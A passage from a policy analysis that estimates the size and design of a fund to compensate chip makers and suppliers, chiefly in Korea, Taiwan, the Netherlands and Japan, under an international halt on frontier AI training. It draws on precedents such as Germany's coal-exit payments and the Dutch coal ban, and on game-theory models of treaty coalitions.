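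Payments in advance would help, and so would a clause letting suppliers exceed the output cap if the fund fell, say, six months behind. Even then, the ban on frontier training would stay in force. Payers would have good reason to take the clause seriously, because Korea and Taiwan would profit from using it. But using it would also increase the supply of AI chips when members were already failing to keep their promises, so the coalition might prefer to rely on advance payments.

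## What the precedents imply for the size and design of a fund

The size of a compensation fund depends heavily on how it measures losses. Under a strict output cap, replacing one year of operating profit would cost about $560 billion if the fund compared profits with those of late 2026, but only about $15 billion if it used 2024. Governments and courts dealt with this problem differently in two coal closures. Germany paid the owners of its coal plants for lost profits, while Dutch courts refused to make their government pay anything.

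### Which arrangements lasted

The table sets the two coal closures beside the earlier cases.

| Case | Who paid whom | What set the amount | Source of the money | What payers could withhold | Did the restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals, 1911 | Owners of breeding islands paid Japan and Canada | A percentage of the harvest | Legal sealskins | Access to markets for unmarked skins | 30 years |
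| Ozone fund, 1991 | Rich countries paid poorer ones | Cost of switching | National budgets | Later instalments | Yes, apart from some illegal production |
| Turkish poppy ban, 1971 | United States paid Turkey | Legal sales, plus development projects | American aid | Unreleased grants | Two seasons |
| Turkish opiate exports, 1981 | American drug companies paid Turkey and India | A reserved share of imports | Ordinary purchases | The reserved market | Yes |
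| Iraq embargo, 1990 | Gulf states and American allies paid Egypt, Turkey, Jordan and others | Estimated losses and politics | Aid, loans and debt relief | Undelivered pledges | Mostly, with tolerated exceptions |
| Iranian turbines, 1998 | United States paid Ukraine | No fixed measure | American aid | About half of Ukraine's annual aid | Yes, but Russia supplied the turbine |
| Chip export controls, 2022 | Nobody | – | – | Waivers and licences | Mostly, though Chinese suppliers grew |
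| German lignite, 2020 | German government paid RWE and LEAG | Lost profit and closure costs | National budget | Later instalments | So far |
| Dutch coal ban, 2019 | Nobody | – | – | – | The courts upheld the ban |

The seal treaty, the ozone fund and the Turkish opiate market each lasted for decades. In all three, the recipients still had a legal income from nearly the same trade. Japan received sealskins, refrigerator factories kept making refrigerators, and Turkish farmers kept growing poppies. Payers could also detect most cheating and punish it by closing a market or stopping a payment. The seal and opiate money came from sales, so no parliament had to renew it. The ozone fund has survived without that advantage, although its members argue over its budget every three years.

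Restraint would be harder to sustain under an AI halt than in these cases. A memory maker could still sell ordinary memory, but for much less, and it would be tempted to return to its old business as long as its plants stood. The cases are few, and each had other causes, so they can't prove what makes restraint last.

Donors pledged $16.2 billion, or about $39 billion in today's prices, to the countries that lost trade with Iraq, much of it as loans. That was by far the largest of the international payments in the table. By comparison, SK Hynix alone has annual revenue of $313 billion at its latest quarterly rate, about 70 times everything the ozone fund has authorised since 1991.

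### How Germany priced its coal plants

A 2020 law requires Germany to stop using coal for electricity by 2038. The government promised the two main lignite (soft brown coal) companies €4.35 billion, with €2.6 billion for RWE and up to €1.75 billion for LEAG. The European Commission had to approve both payments because EU law generally prohibits state aid (DW, *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit*).

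Germany's first calculation assumed that the plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years. The European Commission doubted this in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) because most of RWE's units were already about 50 years old. The time horizon matters because, at Germany's discount rate of 7.5 percent, a steady profit of €100 million a year is worth €260 million today if it lasts three years and about €1.3 billion if it lasts fifty.

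In 2022 Germany submitted a new calculation for RWE that counted profits for at most three years after a unit's closure, and none after 2026. It used prices from the German power exchange, where a plant owner can sell electricity up to three years ahead and buy the carbon permits needed to produce it. The calculation therefore covered only profits that RWE could have locked in at the time. For eight units these came to €2.2 billion in present value. RWE's €2.6 billion arrives in instalments until 2029 and was worth €1.7 billion on the same basis, so the payment didn't exceed the loss.

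Germany never changed the €2.6 billion sum set by the 2020 law, even after RWE agreed to close three of its newest units eight years earlier than planned and after the average price of electricity rose from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022. It looks as though negotiators chose the number, and consultants later showed that it wasn't too high.

LEAG's agreement leaves part of the compensation to be calculated later. The company first receives money for closure costs, such as restoring mines and topping up the incomes of workers who retire early or take other jobs. Compensation for its lost profits depends on a formula that Germany will apply when each plant closes, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. Particle.news' *EU Clears Up to €1.75 Billion in German Aid to Leag* (2025) puts the fixed part at about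 €1.2 billion and the conditional part at up to €550 million.

A chip fund could copy Germany's three-year limit, but it would have trouble copying the formula. People still trade electricity after a lignite plant closes, so the market price can be used to estimate what the plant would have earned. A halt would remove the demand that had set memory prices. The best substitute for a market price may be the long-term supply agreements that memory makers signed before the halt. The fund could count only the contracted volumes and value them at the bottom of the agreed price range. It should pay only where the halt releases the buyer from the contract.

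Germany's nuclear settlement was narrower. In 2010 the government extended the lives of its nuclear plants, then reversed the decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the owners had no general right to the profits from the extension. But they could claim compensation for electricity quotas that an earlier law had given them and they could no longer use, and for investments made in the few months the extension was in force. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies €2.43 billion, of which €1.43 billion went to Swedish state-owned Vattenfall.

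### Why Dutch owners received nothing

The Netherlands banned coal from electricity production in December 2019 and gave the newest plants until 2030 to stop using it. RWE claimed €1.4 billion in damages and Uniper €1 billion, according to DutchNews.nl's *RWE and Uniper lose damages claim for coal plant closure* (2022). Uniper had spent about €1.6 billion on a plant in Rotterdam that started producing electricity in 2014.

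Both companies lost in 2022 and again on appeal. In Uniper's case, the appeal court in The Hague started from the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a state must normally pay when it takes property but not when it only regulates its use (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025). A ban amounts to taking a business only if it leaves the owner with no economic interest in the business and no meaningful use for its assets. Uniper still had a lease of more than 79 years on a well-connected site in Rotterdam's port and had plans for hydrogen there. The court therefore found no taking, even assuming the plant would have to close.

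Uniper could still have won by showing that the ban put an excessive burden on it. The judges gave great weight to what the company knew in April 2009, when it made its final decision to build. The government had warned in 2005 that a new coal plant would last until about 2050, by which time it could no longer emit carbon dioxide. Uniper had expected to capture the plant's emissions at full scale by 2020. The court concluded that a careful investor should have foreseen strict measures if carbon capture failed. The ten-year transition also counted in the government's favour.

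RWE's case over its Amer plant was weaker. The plant already ran entirely on biomass, after a conversion the state had supported with €2.3 billion, so the ban only stopped RWE from going back to coal. Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025) treated the ban as a limit on the plant's use and rejected the claim.

### Claims by chip companies and foreign investors

Most chip companies would fail the Dutch test for a taking. Under MIRI's draft treaty the plants stay open and can make other chips, so SK Hynix and TSMC would keep valuable businesses. Governments that dismantled the plants would face much stronger claims.

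Chip companies have a better case than Uniper had that they were not warned. Dutch ministers spent years warning investors about coal, while the South Korean and Taiwanese governments have encouraged companies to build chip plants. A halt might also begin within months, whereas Uniper had ten years. A government that wants to limit future claims could start warning investors now that it might restrict AI chips. A company that had built a plant in return for a written government promise, such as a CHIPS Act grant, would resemble the German nuclear owners, and its best claim would be for wasted investment.

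National law could change the outcome. South Korea's constitution requires just compensation when the state takes or restricts private property out of public necessity. Korean courts would have to decide whether losing an export boom counts as such a restriction.

Foreign shareholders might go to international arbitration. RWE and Uniper did so against the Netherlands under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investors. They claimed a total of €2.4 billion, according to SOMO, a Dutch research and campaign group. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled RWE's case inadmissible under EU law, and the Dutch government later told parliament that all the international proceedings had ended.

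EU law won't protect South Korea in the same way. The American hedge funds Elliott and Mason both won arbitration awards against it under the US–Korea trade agreement over the government's role in a 2015 merger of Samsung companies, although Korea contested Elliott's award in the English courts. Under the same agreement, regulation for public welfare is only rarely an indirect taking, so a claim over a halt would probably fail. But even a weak claim could worry a finance ministry if billions were at stake. The halt treaty could rule out such claims between members, and the fund could require companies to give up their right to sue before it paid them. Germany's contract with RWE has such a clause, and Vattenfall dropped a claim of about €4.7 billion when it accepted the nuclear settlement.

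### The bill under three rules

A fund could replace lost revenue, replace lost operating profit, or pay only the cost of conversion. The estimates below apply each rule to a training cap that does not limit chip production and to a strict output cap. The next table lists the sales assumptions.

| Group | Annual sales used | Training cap | Strict output cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean memory makers | $756 billion | Prices fall 25% | Prices fall 65% |
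| TSMC | $187 billion | Loses a tenth of its high-performance orders | Loses a third of them |
| ASML | $38 billion | Sales of new machines fall 25% | They fall 75% |
| Japanese equipment makers | $55 billion | All sales fall 25% | They fall 75% |
| Cloud providers | $111 billion | Lose half of this rent | No net loss |

The figures for the memory makers and TSMC are their latest quarterly figures multiplied by four. ASML's are for 2025, and those for the Japanese companies assume that sales have doubled since the year to March 2025. The cloud figure combines what OpenAI pays Microsoft, at the latest quarterly rate, with Anthropic's commitments for the next twelve months. The estimates for an output cap assume that higher rents on existing chips make up for the rent lost from training.

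The memory makers' output and costs stay the same. A quarter of TSMC's costs vary with output. Half the revenue from each lost equipment sale would have been profit. Cloud providers use their chips for eight years instead of four, so they lose about 6 cents of profit for each dollar of lost rent. A dollar buys 1,336 won or 155 yen, and a euro buys $1.15.

The conversion costs are rougher estimates. Under an output cap, each Korean company spends 2 trillion won on changing its production lines, TSMC writes off $10 billion of packaging equipment, and the equipment makers spend 5 percent of annual sales on retraining and severance. A training cap costs these companies a third as much. Under either design, cloud providers lose 1 percent of this year's $670 billion investment on cancelled sites. The results are in billions of dollars, with lost revenue and profit given per year and conversion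 as a one-time cost.

| Group | Revenue, training cap | Revenue, output cap | Profit, training cap | Profit, output cap | Conversion, training cap | Conversion, output cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean memory makers | 189 | 491 | 189 | 491 | 1 | 3 |
| TSMC | 13 | 42 | 11 | 38 | 3 | 10 |
| ASML | 7 | 21 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Japanese equipment makers | 14 | 41 | 7 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Cloud providers | 55 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
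| Total | 278 | 595 | 214 | 560 | 13 | 25 |

Korea would receive 88 percent of the money under the profit rule and an output cap, but only 12 percent under the conversion rule. Its lost revenue and lost profit are equal because the whole loss comes from lower prices. The two rules differ greatly for cloud providers because most of their lost rent would have gone towards replacing chips.

The weakest assumption is how far memory prices would fall. Each further fall of 10 percentage points adds $76 billion a year to the bill, and nobody can predict the fall to within 10 points. The $560 billion estimate is higher than the earlier $470 billion mainly because it uses the latest quarter, rather than the full-year 2026 forecast, as the baseline for Korea's profits. The revenue totals also count some money more than once as it passes down the supply chain.

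### The same losses measured against 2024

The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the annual cost under an output cap would change if the fund paid only when a company's profit fell below its 2024 level.

| Group | Lost profit against late 2026 | Lost profit against 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean memory makers | 491 | 0 |
| TSMC | 38 | 0 |
| ASML | 11 | 8 |
| Japanese equipment makers | 20 | 7 |
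| Total | 560 | 15 |

Even after a 65 percent fall in prices, the Korean companies would earn about $77 billion a year from chips, compared with about $29 billion in 2024. TSMC would earn $72 billion, up from $41 billion. Only the equipment makers would do worse than before the boom, because their customers would have stopped expanding. Under a training cap, the compensation bill would be about $1 billion, all of it for ASML.

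Memory prices could fall further than this for a while. If the Korean companies' chip profits disappeared, they could claim $29 billion a year measured against a 2024 baseline, and the total would rise to $44 billion. That is still less than a tenth of the total measured against a late 2026 baseline.

Neither year is a fair baseline. Using 2024 would leave out real growth in demand and the plants built since, while using late 2026 would treat an extraordinary shortage as normal. An average over several years would include both good and bad ones. SK Hynix and Samsung together made a small operating loss in 2023. Their combined profit from 2023 through 2026, including the forecast for 2026, averages about $147 billion a year. Measured against that average, Korea's loss under an output cap would be about $70 billion a year.

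### When payments enlarge a coalition

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental treaties, where each country would rather others cut pollution. Suppose each ton of pollution does damage m to every country, wherever it is emitted, and cutting q tons costs a country cq²/2. A country acting alone cuts m/c tons, because cutting any more would cost it more than the damage it avoids. In a coalition of n identical countries, each member cuts nm/c tons, because it also counts the damage to the other members.

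A member that leaves saves (n² − 1)m²/2c on its own cuts. But the remaining members then cut less too, and the extra pollution costs the leaver 2(n − 1)m²/c. It stays only if

2(n − 1)m²/c ≥ (n² − 1)m²/2c

This simplifies to n ≤ 3, so a treaty among identical countries is stable only with three or fewer members, no matter how many countries would benefit from a larger one.

*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) found that members can use the gains from cooperation to pay others to join, but that a larger coalition needs some form of commitment, because otherwise the countries that are supposed to pay have a reason to leave. *International Cooperation for Sale* (Barrett, 2001) showed that payments can do much more when countries are very different, because it is then clear that some of them won't join unless someone pays.

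Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008) found in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* that payments can hold together a larger coalition when countries differ in the damage they suffer than when they differ in their costs. One country that suffers four times as much damage as the others can pay three of them to join, and one that suffers 17 times as much can pay nine. If two countries suffer more than the rest, they need to suffer about 130 times as much to hold together a coalition of ten. When only costs differ, payments can hold together no more than two countries.

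A large country has more people and wealth to protect, so it may value safety more than a small one does, even though the danger from AI is common to everyone and the largest differences between countries are in costs. The American economy is about 16 times the size of South Korea's, and China's is about ten times. If the value of safety grows in proportion to the economy, the model with two large payers predicts a coalition of four, enough to include the United States, China and two important suppliers.

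That prediction is only an illustration, because pollution cuts add up country by country, while AI chips depend on a chain of suppliers. If Taiwan or the Netherlands left, the whole halt could fail, so each would lose more by leaving than a country does in the model. This makes a stable agreement among the main suppliers easier.

The gains from a halt would also be large enough to pay for the compensation. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. By that measure, lowering the risk that AI kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $4.4 trillion to the United States alone, nearly eight times the annual bill of $560 billion. The difficulty is getting voters and politicians to believe in the risk and keep paying.

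*Side Payments in World Politics* (Kapstein 2025) argues that side payments work only if they are credible, which requires binding agreements. But no court can force a great power to pay. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs notes that rich countries have paid billions less in climate funding than they promised. A fund that held several years of payments in advance would be much more credible than a pledge.

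Offering money can also make countries wait for it. China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty until rich countries promised to pay. If a coalition announced a large chip fund early, suppliers who would have joined for nothing might want a share.

### The case for paying nothing

Critics of compensation can argue that nobody guaranteed the profits of the boom. SK Hynix earns an operating margin of 80 percent because its customers are short of memory. When the price falls, those customers keep the difference. A fund that replaced the lost profit would be compensating sellers for the end of shortage prices.

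This is a good argument against a moral right to the profits. It is less useful to negotiators, who may need Korea's cooperation whether or not Korea deserves the money, but it supports a baseline well below the late-2026 level.

The profits may also disappear without a halt. Handy expects memory prices to return to their 2024 levels, and if that happened before the negotiations ended, the coalition would save hundreds of billions of dollars. But governments that believed the danger was urgent couldn't wait for a market crash. They could instead agree in advance to pay only if profits fell below a fixed floor. Payments would then depend on actual profits, which auditors can check, rather than on a guess about how long the boom would have lasted. To give companies a reason to keep earning, the fund could cover only part of the shortfall.

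Fear of losing control of a superintelligence might be enough to make states join. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, summarises a model in which an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens the country that builds it as much as it threatens that country's rivals. Suppose winning the race safely is worth 100, losing control costs 300, and the chance of losing control is 30 percent. The expected value of racing is then 70 − 90 = −20, so even a selfish state would prefer a halt. The essay accepts that the major powers don't seem to see the race this way yet.

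The model describes countries racing to build superintelligence, but most countries that supply chips aren't in that race. South Korea could agree that the danger was terrible and still hope that others would stop while it kept selling memory chips. Trade penalties could reduce that temptation, as they did for Taiwan under the ozone treaty, but a coalition couldn't easily boycott TSMC or ASML.

A more serious objection to paying Korea is that if the United States, China and Taiwan had all joined a halt with an output cap, Korea would lose most of its AI sales even if it refused to sign. High-bandwidth memory is useful only beside AI processors, and most of those come from Taiwan. The earlier inequality assumes instead that a state keeps its income L if it stays outside the agreement. In the earlier example, joining without a payment was worth 40 and staying out was worth 80. If 50 of the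 60 units of lost income would disappear anyway, staying out is worth only 30, and Korea does better by joining, even without a payment.

This greatly weakens Korea's bargaining position once the others have signed. Before then, Korea could still lobby Washington against the treaty. The coalition would also want inspectors in Korean memory plants, and an angry government could make their work difficult. Turkey's poppy ban shows how quickly a new government can end an agreement that voters resent. The best reason to pay Korea may therefore be to keep the halt going after Korea signs.

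### A payment the coalition could afford

If the aim is lasting cooperation, the fund could cover lost taxes and wages but not shareholders' losses. Korea taxes large companies' profits at about 25 percent, so under an output cap it would lose about $18 billion a year in tax, measured against the four-year average. Replacing lost Dutch and Japanese taxes would add about $9 billion, even measured against the boom. TSMC would still earn more than its four-year average of about $60 billion, so Taiwan would have no claim under this rule.

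Workers would need separate help, as LEAG's workers do. Paying 50,000 chip workers $60,000 each a year would cost $3 billion annually. The total of about $30 billion a year is less than the Iraq embargo aid in today's prices. The charge of 20 cents per chip-hour would raise $21 billion, and governments would have to provide the other $9 billion.

The payments should shrink as the losses do. If the fund paid the full amount in the first year, two-thirds in the second and one-third in the third, it would need $60 billion altogether. The coalition could put that money aside before the halt began and release it as inspectors confirmed that each country was keeping its promises.

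Korea might reject this offer, which would cover less than 5 percent of what its memory makers would lose compared with late 2026. The Korean government has also planned its spending around the boom, and its answer would depend largely on how long it privately expected the boom to last. Taiwan might object too, since a tax rule would give it nothing while it lost orders and perhaps some security. Taiwan might settle for guaranteed access to ASML's machines.
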